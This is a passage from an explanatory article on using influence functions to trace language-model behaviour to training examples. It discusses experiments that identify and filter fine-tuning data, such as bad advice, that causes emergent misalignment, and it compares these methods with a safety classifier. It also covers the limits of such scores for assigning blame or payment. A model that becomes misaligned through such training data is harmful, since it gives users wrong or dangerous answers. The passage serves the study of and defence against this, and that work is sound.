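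Paulo and colleagues also tested scores between the extremes by dividing the training data into ten equal groups by score and training on each group separately. Misalignment generally rose with the score, though not at every step. This is good evidence that scores are informative on average over groups of 590 examples, but it can't show whether the examples within a group are in the right order.

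Different rankings can also succeed at the same task. *Concept Influence* compared four methods on four datasets that cause emergent misalignment. Two methods used gradients and two used directions in the network's activations, and scores correlated more within each pair than between the pairs. Removing the highest-scoring examples reduced misalignment substantially in every setting. We therefore can't infer from successful filtering which of two differing rankings is right about a given example.

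A filter can be better at reducing misalignment without being better at recognizing harmful text. In one test, Paulo and colleagues mixed good and bad advice in equal parts. WildGuard, a safety classifier, ranked a random bad example above a random good one 99.98% of the time, compared with 91.7% for EK-FAC. But filtering by EK-FAC changed the misalignment rate at least as much as filtering by WildGuard. In Rosser and Lee's test, the activation method removed fewer harmful examples than EK-FAC but left only half as much misalignment.

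These tests support the explanatory claim even less. Paulo and colleagues asked a language model to rate the bad advice on qualities such as wrongness, overconfidence and potential for harm. Wrongness and overconfidence correlated moderately with influence, but selecting training data by these ratings changed misalignment less than selecting it by influence. They conclude that influence scores identify which examples matter but don't explain why.

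### Finding hypotheses and assigning responsibility

The forum post *If influence functions are not approximating leave-one-out* accepts that influence functions don't predict the effect of removing data from a neural network, and proposes using them to form hypotheses about which changes to a dataset would change a model's behaviour. In one case, influence scores suggested that a language model trained on statements of the form "A is B" would not learn "B is A", and separate experiments later confirmed this.

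*explaining undesirable model behavior*, an article about work at the Jinesis AI Lab and EuroSafeAI, makes the more ambitious claim that influence functions can trace harmful answers to particular documents and determine whether the model, for example, absorbed propaganda or made something up because it had too little data. It calls such documents "causal drivers", which combines the counterfactual claim with the explanatory one. A high influence score alone supports neither. The combined claim is a reasonable hypothesis to test by retraining the model without the documents, and then with their content changed.

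Relying on the scores is hardest to justify when a decision follows directly from them. Sindlinger and colleagues warn that misidentified documents could lead to unfair payment, unwarranted blame or the removal of the wrong data. A commenter on the forum post points to the underlying problem with the PBRF, which is that a model that learned an example and was later pushed to get it wrong is not the same as a model that never learned it. If an author asks to be paid because a model learned from her book, the relevant comparison is with a model that never learned from it.

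Which counterfactual is needed also depends on the decision. Blaming a document for what a deployed model did requires knowing how that model's training run would have gone without the document. Deciding whether to exclude a source from future models requires the average effect over many runs. Even a perfect leave-one-out result may not be enough to set payments. If two publishers supplied the same article, each could be owed nothing because the other's copy would remain, although the model depended on the article. A payment scheme also needs a rule for dividing joint effects among documents.

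Someone using the scores to choose which documents to test by retraining can tolerate many errors, because the retraining will reveal them. In the medicine example, a developer trying to fix the model can test both P and Q, and the disagreement between LiSSA and EK-FAC adds one document to the list. Someone deciding whether the person who wrote P is to blame needs the results of those tests first.
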